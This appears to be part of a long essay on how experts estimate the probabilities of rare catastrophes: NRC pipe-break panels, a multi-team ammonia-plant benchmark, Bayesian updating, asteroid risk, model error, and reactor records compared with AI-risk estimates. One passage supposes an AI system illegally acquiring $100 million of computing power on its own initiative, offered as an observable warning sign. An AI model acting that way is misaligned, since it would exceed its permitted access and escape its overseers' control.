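Because the ratios needed a reference value, four of the panelists estimated frequencies for five well-defined pipe systems, which the NRC called base cases. Two used operating records and two used fracture calculations. William Galyean of the Idaho national laboratory started from 2,647 years of American reactor operation without a single loss of coolant large enough to count. Dividing zero events by 2,647 years would give an implausible frequency of zero, so he used a Bayesian prior that carries very little information, which in practice meant counting half an event. This gave a total frequency of about 0.0002 a year.

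He divided this total between pipes and other parts, and then among the pipe systems, according to how many cracks and leaks plants had found in each. He reduced the frequency by a factor of about three for each step up in break size, which made his estimate for the largest of the six size categories about 300 times lower than for the smallest. Earlier estimates and some research supported the factor of three, but there had been no large breaks to test it against.

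Panelists then picked a base case and estimated how much more or less often some other pipe or vessel part would fail. For example, with invented figures, if the base case breaks once in a million years and a panelist thinks another pipe is five times as likely to break, the estimate is five breaks in a million years. Panelists gave a range and written reasons for each ratio. They discussed their answers in day-long individual interviews, so that a confident colleague couldn't sway them, and could revise them after a group meeting. Many preferred the base cases derived from operating records, and some didn't use base cases at all.

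The NRC and the panel also had to decide what to leave out. The estimates assume that plants follow the rules and keep operating much as they have. They exclude earthquakes, which the NRC studied separately, as well as violent pressure surges and loads dropped by cranes. Many panelists believed that a bad safety culture could make breaks much more frequent at a particular plant. They didn't adjust for it because they expected regulators to deal with such plants and didn't think a few of them would change the industry average.

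### What the panel estimated

These are the combined estimates for pressurised water reactors, given as the number of breaks per million years of one plant's life:

| Width of break | Lower bound (5%) | Median | Mean | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an inch or more | 690 | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| 3 inches or more | 0.21 | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches or more | 0.014 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
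| 31 inches or more | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

For the widest breaks, the panel's median frequency is about one in 800 million years. The mean is 24 times higher, because even a small chance that the true frequency is much higher raises the mean a lot. The median is also more than a thousand times the figure from the 1980s crack calculations, although the panel also considered parts other than pipes. For the smallest breaks, there were enough records for a comparison, and the panel's mean was about twice the frequency estimated from the records.

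The panelists agreed about much of the engineering. Nearly all thought welds were the most likely places to fail, and most thought a complete break of a small pipe was generally more likely than an equally large hole in a bigger pipe. They disagreed far more about the numbers. The NRC calculated 95 percent confidence bounds to show how much the panelists differed, and the upper and lower bounds were up to a factor of 1,000 apart. Disagreement grew with the size of the break because the panelists had to extrapolate further from the failures that had occurred.

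In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates spanned a factor of 48. The pipe experts' spread was measured differently, but both groups clearly disagreed widely. The pipe experts, however, were disagreeing about how far to extrapolate from a large body of evidence, and the AI experts had no comparable evidence. By June 2004, an international database held about 4,600 pipe failures, most of them far less serious than the breaks in question.

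### Averaging people who disagree by a factor of thousands

Suppose one expert thinks a pipe breaks once in 100 million years and another thinks it breaks once in 10,000 years. The geometric mean (the square root of the two frequencies multiplied together) is once in a million years. The ordinary average is fifty times higher, about once in 20,000 years, and depends almost entirely on the second expert's estimate.

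The NRC used geometric means for its main results, which were close to the median panelist's view. In its *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005), it asked the public whether this averaging method was appropriate. For the final version, the NRC tested several of its choices, including how to correct for overconfidence, and found that the averaging method affected the results most. Arithmetic averaging gave significantly higher means and upper bounds.

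Neither method is correct in every case. The geometric mean is reasonable if you want to know what a typical expert thinks. But if you think the two experts are equally likely to be right, your own probability of a break next year should be the ordinary average of theirs. The NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose, so users have to make another judgment about which results suit theirs.

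The rule that prompted the study, 10 CFR 50.46a, was still a proposal in 2008. The NRC's staff considered the full range of results, rather than just the main table, when choosing a break size for the rule. The NRC dropped the proposal in 2016.

By then, Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008) had already worked out how to use the panel's estimates in the NRC's standard risk models, in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. The NRC keeps one of these models for each American plant. They used the panel's geometric means because the models are supposed to contain central estimates. The boundary between medium and large breaks ranged from about 4 to 13 inches in documents for individual pressurised water reactors, so they used a rounded average of 6 inches. One of their two proposed methods gives a frequency of about one large break in 370,000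 years of operation.

Eide and colleagues also compared the panel's estimates with American records from 1988 to 2007. They thought twenty years was long enough to give a reasonable frequency for small breaks, but not for medium or large ones. So for a large break, the plant model starts with a frequency derived from twelve experts' ratios, and the analyst multiplies it by pump failure rates based on counted failures.

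### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

The pipe study shows how far experts differ when they answer the same questions, but in practice an analyst also decides which questions to ask. To find out how much that choice affects results, European researchers had seven teams analyse the same chemical site in the ASSURANCE project, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001.

The site stored ammonia, a toxic gas that becomes liquid when cooled or compressed. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, several pipelines, and unloading arms for ships and trucks. The teams came from companies, research institutes, a university and a national regulator. They worked from the same documents, and could visit the site once and ask the staff questions.

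*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the frequencies that six teams gave for the same list of accidents. It also reports the results of a second round, in which the teams had to share some basic assumptions. The frequencies below are from the first round, in accidents per million years.

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio | Ratio in second round |
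|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant breaks | 59 | 730 | 12 | 19 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 0.5 | 13 | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015 | 0.23 | 150 | 3,100 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 | 5,800 | 1,400 | 620 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 0.02 | 400 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 | 3,700 | 25,000 | 14,000 |

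Most of the 20,000-fold difference over the 10-inch pipe came from how much pipe the teams counted and how long they assumed it was in use. The teams counted anything from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and others that it was in use all or nearly all the time. An analyst who counted 900 metres in constant use would get an answer nearly 40,000 times higher than one who counted 10 metres in use for 20 hours a year, even if they agreed exactly on how often a metre of working pipe breaks. The rates per metre that the teams used for this pipe were within a factor of about two of each other.

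For the second round, the organisers told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe, in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the highest estimate was then only six times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues blamed the confusion partly on limited contact with the plant's staff and partly on vaguely worded scenarios. In a real assessment, an analyst could probably have found out the pipe's length by phoning the plant.

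The truck's unloading arm is a more worrying case, because the shared assumptions hardly narrowed the range of estimates. One team considered four possible causes of the accident: a fracture of the arm, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange (the rim where two pipes join), and a bad connection between flanges. General failure data existed only for the fracture. The team guessed the other three, and its guesses added up to far more than the figure for the fracture. Without this team, the highest estimate in the second round would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times.

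Trucks do drive off while still connected and workers do make bad connections, so a careful analyst should consider both, and this team shouldn't be dismissed as wrong for doing so. Each cause it added did require more guessing. A team that used a single published failure rate guessed less, but it assumed that whoever compiled the rate had counted such mistakes and that they were as common at this site as elsewhere.

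For some accidents, the shared assumptions widened the spread. Estimates for the rupture of a truck's tank were within a factor of 150 of each other before and differed by a factor of 3,100 afterward. Lauridsen and colleagues write that most of the remaining differences were between one and two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the only exception, but their table shows that the truck's tank was another. Some of the agreement in the first round was presumably luck, with one team's low failure rate offsetting its assumption of heavy use.

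The teams still disagreed in the second round for several reasons. They took failure rates from different published collections, and sometimes took different numbers from the same collection because they disagreed about which was relevant. Some included damage from outside or the failure of nearby valves, and others didn't. One multiplied a general failure rate by five to account for local conditions. Lauridsen and colleagues call this variation "operational" uncertainty. It comes from analysts' choices and working constraints, and remains even when the underlying science is well understood.

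### They agreed about what to worry about

The six teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. Nearly all of them put the ship's unloading arm or the 4-inch pipe at or near the top in the first round, and all of them put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. A plant manager deciding which equipment to inspect first would have received similar advice from almost any of the six.

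The seventh team came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It counted how many independent failures an accident would require, instead of estimating frequencies. By this count, accidents with a truck's tank or unloading arm were among the most likely, while an accident with the ship's unloading arm was among the least likely because it required four separate failures. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is, since four weak barriers may fail more often than one strong one.

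Town planners need the teams to agree on distances as well as on the ranking of accidents, because they have to draw a line on a map. In the same calm weather, the teams' estimates of how far gas from a ruptured pressurised tank would stay concentrated enough to kill one person in a hundred ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished and released everything at once, while others assumed that the inner tank broke and the concrete wall around it held the liquid.

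ASSURANCE was the second European exercise of this kind. According to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, eleven teams took part in the first, from 1988 to 1990. Their results also differed greatly, but the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail, so ASSURANCE split the work into stages and compared the teams at each one. Markert and colleagues quote a remark, which they call rather provocative, that risk analysis is "more an art than an exact scientific discipline". In a third exercise, described by Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, national teams took the role of government inspectors and reviewed an existing analysis instead of producing their own.

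### Numbers from experts since 1975

Risk analysts relied on experts from the start. According to Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement*, the Reactor Safety Study was the first to use expert judgments extensively. It needed them because a reactor model requires more data than anyone had collected. Goossens and Cooke also report that a 1978 analysis of the chemical industry around Canvey Island, England, took most of its data from experts. Nobody attempted a carefully structured procedure for questioning experts until the NRC's 1990 study of five reactors.

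Some early estimates stayed in use for a long time. The 1990 study took its prior for pipe breaks from the 1975 estimates, which were based on oil and gas pipelines, and updated it to reflect that no such breaks had happened since. The 1975 figure for a large break, 0.0003 a year, is nearly 200 times the 2008 panel's mean for breaks of 7 inches or more in pressurised water reactors. Using the older figure was cautious, but it also relied on a judgment that pipelines were a good enough reference class for reactors.

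Reactor models also have to estimate how often operators make mistakes. After a pipe breaks, for example, an operator may have to switch the emergency pumps to a new source of water before the first runs out. Real emergencies are too rare to calculate from records how often people fail at such a task.

Goossens and Cooke describe one way to fill the gap, in which experts compare tasks two at a time and say which is more prone to error. With 20 tasks there are 190 pairs, so the analyst can check whether each expert is consistent. The comparisons rank the tasks, and if the error rates for a few of them are known, the analyst can use those rates to turn the ranking into probabilities. For example, if operators fail at one task once in 1,000 attempts and at another once in 10, a task ranked between them gets a probability between those two rates. Comparing tasks is easier for experts than naming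 a probability, but the method doesn't indicate how uncertain the result is.

Analysts have many other methods for estimating human error, which differ in scope and in their underlying models of behaviour. In 2008, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, saw a need to check these methods against what people actually do. An international project had begun to compare the methods' predictions with the performance of operating crews in a reactor simulator in Norway. Boring and colleagues wanted to know whether the predictions were accurate and whether different competent teams would get the same answer from the same method. They note that teams could agree and still be wrong, just as two examiners can give an essay the same grade and both misjudge how well the student knows the subject.

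### Where the judgment sits in a plant model

The analysts in these studies don't seem to have disagreed because of different views about what probability means. Lauridsen and colleagues mention such views as a possible source of variation, but don't include them among the causes they found for the spread in frequencies.

The twelve pipe experts' ratios for large breaks were judgment as an input. The averaging and the decision to leave out earthquakes were judgment in construction. At the ammonia plant, most of the judgment was in construction, because the teams usually took failure rates from published collections but differed over which to use and what to apply them to. The main exception was one team's guesses about the truck's unloading arm, which were inputs. Human-error probabilities are also judgment as an input when they come from experts' comparisons, though observations from a simulator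 can replace some of that judgment.

Failure estimates for pumps, valves and other moving parts need much less expert judgment, because these parts fail often enough to leave plentiful records. The NRC left stuck valves and leaking pump seals out of the pipe study, noting that analysts could count these failures. Steam generator tubes, which don't move, have also ruptured often enough to count, about once per 300 years of plant operation. The panel still estimated how often they rupture, because it wasn't clear that past ruptures were a good guide to newer equipment.

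A single scenario can combine all these kinds of number. The panel estimated that a large pipe breaks about 2.7 times in a million years of operation. If records show that the emergency pumps all fail in one case out of 1,000, a scenario with both failures happens about 2.7 times in a billion years. Collecting twice as many pump records would make the pump figure more precise but wouldn't improve the pipe estimate, and the panel's upper bound for a break of 7 inches or more is over 400 times its lower bound. Analysts have much better data for a scenario in which a plant loses outside electricity and its diesel generators then fail to start. Both have happened many times, so nearly every number can come from records up to the point where an operator has to act.

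## When observations can overrule an analyst's judgment

Nobody convenes an expert panel to estimate how often emergency pumps fail to start, because the records would soon show whether the panel was wrong. The records for the largest pipes are too short to check an estimate of how often they fail. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how long a record must be to settle a disagreement, and to explain why no amount of data would settle some disagreements.

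### Two analysts and a long wait

Suppose two analysts disagree about how often an accident happens. The first expects it once a century on average, a rate of 0.01 a year, and the second once in 10,000 years, a rate of 0.0001. Neither is certain, so each describes the possible rates with a gamma distribution, which is easy to update. It has a shape *a* and a number of years *b*, and its mean is *a*/*b*. Both analysts choose a shape of 1, so *b* is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second.

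If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, and the analysts see *k* of them in *T* years, Bayes' theorem moves each analyst's mean to

(1 + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

The first analyst's prior therefore has the same weight as one accident in 100 years of records, and the second's has the same weight as one in 10,000 years. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives (10,000 + *T*) / (100 + *T*), because the number of accidents cancels out. If no accident happens, the estimates change as follows.

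| Years observed | First analyst | Second analyst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0001 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.000091 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000033 | 1.5 |

Fifty years without an accident cut the first analyst's estimate by a third and barely change the second's. If there had been one accident in that time, both estimates would be twice as high as after 50 years without one, so the analysts would still be 67 times apart. But the accident would be strong evidence about which analyst to believe. The first gave exactly one accident in 50 years a probability of 22 percent, and the second gave it 0.5 percent. A regulator who had trusted them equally should then favour the first by 45 to 1. Fifty years without an accident would favour the second by only 1.5 to 1.

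Observing 400 similar plants for 50 years provides 20,000 plant-years of experience. Combining their records assumes that a year at one plant is comparable to a year at another. The analysts must also agree on the likelihood, which is how probable any record would be for a given true rate. If the first analyst thinks only the last 5 of the 50 years resembled present conditions, that analyst's estimate falls only to 0.0095, still 96 times the second's.

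The rate must also be stable, and the pipe experts had seen cracking become ten times as common within a few years. If plants are wearing out and accidents are becoming more frequent, the two analysts will converge on the past average and both be too optimistic about the next decade. Finally, neither analyst can have ruled out the true rate at the start. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability, so an analyst who gives zero probability to every rate above 0.001 will still do so after any number of accidents.

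### How much of the asteroid estimate is observed

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody can deduce the probability of an existential catastrophe, except one caused by an asteroid. They say scientists can use thousands of small impacts to infer how often large ones occur, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. They think this works only because an impact is a purely physical event.

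Observations can overrule an analyst's judgment about how often asteroids hit the Earth. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) estimates how often objects of each size hit, using craters formed on the Moon's dark plains over the past 3 billion years. Telescopes provide a separate estimate. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5 million asteroids on realistic orbits for 150 years and counted three collisions with Earth, or 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. By mid-2023, surveys had found 10,502 asteroids at least 140 metres wide, probably a little under half of the total. That implies about 22,800 asteroids of that size, and an impact by one of them about once in 11,000 years.

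This figure still depends partly on judgment. Astronomers usually infer an asteroid's size from its brightness by assuming how much light it reflects, and published estimates of the share already found range from 38 to 55 percent. One simulated collision more or fewer would have changed the answer by a third. Even so, most of the estimates Nugent and colleagues collected from 1941 onwards lie between one impact in 100,000 years and one in 10,000. The exception, from 1997, is one in 2,000. Nugent and colleagues take the general agreement as a sign that undiscovered asteroids move much like discovered ones, except possibly objects from outside the solar system.

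Estimating how often large impacts occur also requires less extrapolation than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because they have left craters too. The impact that probably killed the dinosaurs left a crater in Mexico about 200 kilometres wide. The main assumption is that the average impact rate over billions of years still applies.

The size of impact that would cause a global catastrophe is much less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scientists can calculate it from nuclear weapons test data and a few assumptions from physics. The calculation finds how much dust would darken the skies and cause agriculture to collapse. Morrison and colleagues followed the same steps. Fine dust in the stratosphere blocks sunlight, and a temperature drop of a few degrees over many months ruins harvests. Few countries store a year's food, so people starve, and economies and governments may collapse. Morrison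 and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and admitted that it was very difficult to estimate how well society would cope.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro and a page by NASA also give thresholds:

| Source | Energy in megatons of TNT | Width of asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | 50,000 to 5 million, most likely 500,000 | Just under 1 km to just under 4 km |
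| Sagan and Ostro | 100,000 | 1.5 km |
| NASA | About 1 million | 1 to 2 km |

These three opinions aren't independent, because Morrison worked at NASA, and Sagan and Ostro drew attention to a report he had led. Morrison's range for the threshold energy of a catastrophe spans a factor of 100. *Environmental Perturbations Caused by the Impacts of Asteroids and Comets* (Toon, Zahnle and colleagues, 1997) estimates that impacts of 10,000 megatons happen about once in 60,000 years and impacts of 100,000 megatons about once in 300,000. An impact with ten times the energy is therefore about five times rarer. If that pattern continues, a hundredfold range in the threshold means a 25-fold range in how often a catastrophe happens.

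Later work has not removed the judgment. Mathias (2019), in a presentation for NASA, described its baseline model of global effects as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics", although these effects were the largest hazard in the overall assessment. Climate simulations can improve the physics. Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, simulated the dust from an asteroid about 500 metres wide. They found cooling of up to 4°C and an initial drop of 20 to 30 percent in photosynthesis, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Asteroid impact could trigger climate chaos, but oceans might thrive*. If a few degrees of cooling are enough to cause mass starvation, the threshold could be well below one kilometre. But Dai and Timmermann didn't estimate how many people would die.

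Baum surveyed asteroid risk studies in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018) and found that most concentrate on physical and environmental effects. They model some human consequences in little detail and leave out others, such as a government mistaking the explosion for a nuclear attack. Morrison and colleagues thought an impact near their threshold would probably destabilise civilisation but wouldn't threaten the species. So the probability of an impact large enough to collapse agriculture, the threshold Narayanan and Kapoor use, isn't a probability of extinction either.

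Asteroids are still an exception because once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually tell whether it will hit Earth in the coming decades. This has little to do with the threshold. If the asteroid will miss, nobody needs to know how many people it would have killed. In December 2004, astronomers found a non-negligible chance that Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres wide, would hit Earth in 2029. Later observations ruled that out, according to the US National Academies. None of the asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, and Nugent and colleagues estimate that this could remove 38 to 55 percent of the estimated impact probability. No survey can rule out danger from AI systems in this way before anyone has built them.

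### When the record fits both explanations

Suppose engineers at the two-pump plant test the main pump every Monday and the backup every Thursday. After 10,000 tests they know each pump's failure rate precisely, but they have learned nothing about whether the two fail together, because independent pumps and pumps with a shared weakness would produce the same records. The core damage frequency could still be anything from zero to 0.0005 a year. More tests of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, so the engineers would need to test both pumps at once.

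*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI catastrophe is a case like this with no equivalent of the joint test. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure from the available evidence. Its example is the probability of an asteroid impact, because observations of the orbit lead everyone towards the same answer. For AI, a theory that predicts disaster and a theory that predicts safety may both fit everything that has happened so far. Posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and people keep the odds they started with.

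The essay then discusses how far apart reasonable priors could be, using the example of ideal reasoners who favour theories that take fewer binary digits to state as a computer program. Each extra digit halves a theory's prior probability, but a theory that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If disaster takes ten digits more than safety in one language and ten fewer in another, a reasoner using the first language starts at about 1,000 to 1 against disaster, and a reasoner using the second starts at about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Averaging over many theories wouldn't narrow this gap if the choice of language favours all the dangerous ones together.

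This arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the likelihood ratio staying near 1, which the essay assumes and does not show. Its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place is false for any theory on which the chance of disaster is steady. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the probability of a thousand years without disaster is about one in 22,000, and at 0.0001 it is about 90 percent. The claim holds only for theories that predict no disaster until AI reaches some level of ability. For those theories, a thousand years without such an AI would be no evidence at all, but a thousand years of living safely alongside one would be strong evidence.

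A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that aliens who saw a Moon-sized object heading straight for their planet could surely estimate their chance of extinction, even if the planet had never suffered an impact. The essay's author agreed, because the aliens would know the physics from other observations. That reply is sensible, but it means that the lack of precedent in the essay's title doesn't by itself prevent an estimate. The problem with AI is that people disagree about how it would cause a catastrophe, and whether research can settle that disagreement is an open question.

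The essay also argues that new evidence can push people further apart. If an AI system finds many security flaws in software, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while another expects the scare to lead to regulation that makes later systems safer. The essay models the gap between them as a random walk. If more than half of new observations widen the gap, it tends to grow. But if four in ten widen it and the rest narrow it by equal steps, closing it takes only about five times as long as if every observation narrowed it. The essay doesn't estimate the actual proportion. The person who expects regulation has also made a prediction, and should lose confidence if no regulation follows.

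Another argument is about the definition of existential catastrophe. Some people define it as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a limited time. The essay proves that any test that gives an answer after a finite time must misclassify some possible futures. People disagree about the definition, and Greaves surveys several candidates in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. But forecasters can avoid this difficulty by asking about something with a deadline, such as whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a given five-year period. Misclassifying a very unlikely future also has little effect on an estimate.

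The essay's remedy is better than its proofs. People who disagree should look for an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and agree in advance how seeing it would change their minds. The example for AI is a system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own initiative. If catastrophe requires this event, catastrophe can't be more likely than the event. Observations could then lower a high estimate, although someone would still have to judge how likely catastrophe is once the event has happened.

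### The chance that the model is wrong

Even when observations determine all the numbers in a model, its structure may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be in that case. They conclude that anyone who tries to account for this possibility is guessing.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, accept that an argument can't fully allow for its own failure, but they think people can use evidence from outside it. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument in a risk report is sound, then

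P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A report gives only P(*X* given *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

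To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look at how often scientists make serious errors. One study they cite estimated that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. Errors can occur in a model or in the theory behind it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. When Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, the theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

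The safety case for particle colliders depended on such an argument. Physicists had considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet, and one influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had relied on the Earth's survival so far, even though nobody could have observed its destruction. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion. A flaw in a reassuring argument therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is real.

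According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A number that small can describe the risk only if the physics behind it is right. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the physics is wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be about 10⁻¹², which is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

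The formula's weak point is P(*X* given not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. Nobody has a set of failed arguments about the end of the world from which to count how often disaster followed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about half of the problem, because past errors offer a rough guide to how often models fail, though people still have to judge which models are comparable. But the risk when an unprecedented model fails is a guess.

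How much the possibility of model error matters depends on the original estimate. For the two-pump plant, a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong and a core damage frequency of 0.001 a year in that case would add 0.00001 to the original 0.00005. The operating record also limits how large the error could be, because if each reactor in a fleet melted down once a decade, the accidents would soon appear in the record. For an AI estimate of 10 percent, correcting for model error could move the estimate up or down. If there is an even chance that the reasoning is unsound, the overall probability could be anything from 5 to 55 percent, depending on the risk if it is unsound.

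Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider contains three such arguments. The first is that the black holes would evaporate. The second is that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a reliable test of their safety. The third is that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Arguments that share some physics provide less protection.

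*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes two ways out of "model-land", the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are all true. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. People who forecast the climate of 2100 can't, so they need expert judgment about how far to trust the model. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had a range of temperatures for 2100 that covered 90 percent of the models' results. After thousands of hours of work on the models, its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling inside that range.

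That correction was a judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor might call it a guess. But Thompson and Smith point out that anyone who reports a model's output as a real-world probability implicitly judges the model's structure to be perfect. The panel at least made its judgment openly, and its scientists knew where their models had failed before.

### Scenarios nobody imagined

Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to apply Bayes' theorem to the "other" category, which covers accidents missing from the list. The two analysts' calculation shows that after 20,000 years without such an accident, even people whose initial estimates differed by a factor of 100 would nearly agree on a low frequency. They still couldn't dismiss the category, because at a frequency of 0.00015 a year, three times the core damage frequency in the two-pump plant, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no accidents in that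 time.

The count of accidents in the "other" category stays at zero however often analysts are surprised, because they move each accident out of the category as soon as it happens. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, they modeled fires separately. A better method would be to fix the list of accidents on a certain date and count later ones that weren't on it. Two such accidents in 20,000 years would raise the first analyst's estimate to 0.00015 a year, three times the estimate with none.

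The historical record is even harder to use for threats to all of humanity. An event that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, and some researchers think this makes the past look misleadingly safe. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it creates no such bias. Either way, a long history is little evidence about technologies that are only a few years old. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* includes a table of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which puts the probability of "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" at about 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. This is Kaplan and Garrick's category, and there is hardly any data to update it, so the estimate is almost entirely the prior.

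Kaplan and Garrick had another answer to critics who opposed nuclear reactors because the list of possible accidents could never be complete. They argued that the alternatives to reactors also have consequences nobody has thought of, so incompleteness can't by itself favour one choice over another. This is a fair reply to someone who mentions unknown dangers on only one side. Narayanan and Kapoor could say the same to people who want to restrict AI, since restrictions may have unforeseen effects too.

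But the unknown dangers needn't be equally large on both sides. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. There is no plausible way for that to happen, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. With a collider, physicists could describe ways in which running it might destroy the Earth, but had no matching list for leaving it switched off. Kaplan and Garrick's use of Bayes' theorem leads to a similar conclusion. Starting from the first analyst's prior, the estimated rate of unimagined accidents is about 0.0001 a year for an option with 10,000 years of experience without one, and about 0.009 a year for an option with 10 such years.

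## Whether the final probability can be tested

Commercial reactors have now run long enough that anyone can compare the models' accident frequencies with the actual record. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. If the reactor models passed this test, that would be a good reason to trust them more than an AI estimate, however much judgment went into both.

### Predicted and actual core damage

By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors in which fuel melted, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima Daiichi. Companies hoping to build reactors in India had quoted frequencies hundreds or thousands of times lower. The French company Areva claimed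 about 7 in ten million a year for its new design. Raju used a prior that treated all frequencies as equally likely and calculated a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency was as low as Areva's figure.

However, all the accidents happened at older reactors, and Areva's claim was about a new one. Raju allowed for this with a second model, in which safety improves as the industry gains experience, and the probability was still only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But Raju assumed in advance that reactors had become at most 50 times safer than the early ones. If the early reactors were at least as dangerous as the record's average, that limit means the accident rate now can't be below about one in 100,000 years, which is far above Areva's figure. Reactors may not have improved even that much. Rose and Sweeting, who estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign of learning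 from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used.

Models of existing plants are a fairer test. For American reactors, Siu and colleagues report estimates from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year. If every reactor in the world had the highest of these frequencies, the expected number of accidents by the end of 2012 would be about 1.5. The chance of seeing at least as many accidents as happened depends on how one counts the accidents.

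| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| All eight reactors | 8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 200 |
| Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each | 3 | 1 in 5 |

Raju prefers to count the Fukushima reactors separately, because the operating years of each are in the total. But the calculation assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so a count of six suits this test better than eight. The count of three leaves out the accidents at Greifswald and Saint-Laurent, one of which melted 50 kilograms of fuel. It is debatable whether that amounts to "core damage" as the models define it. Comparing a model with the record therefore also takes judgment, and published estimates based on the record range from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500.

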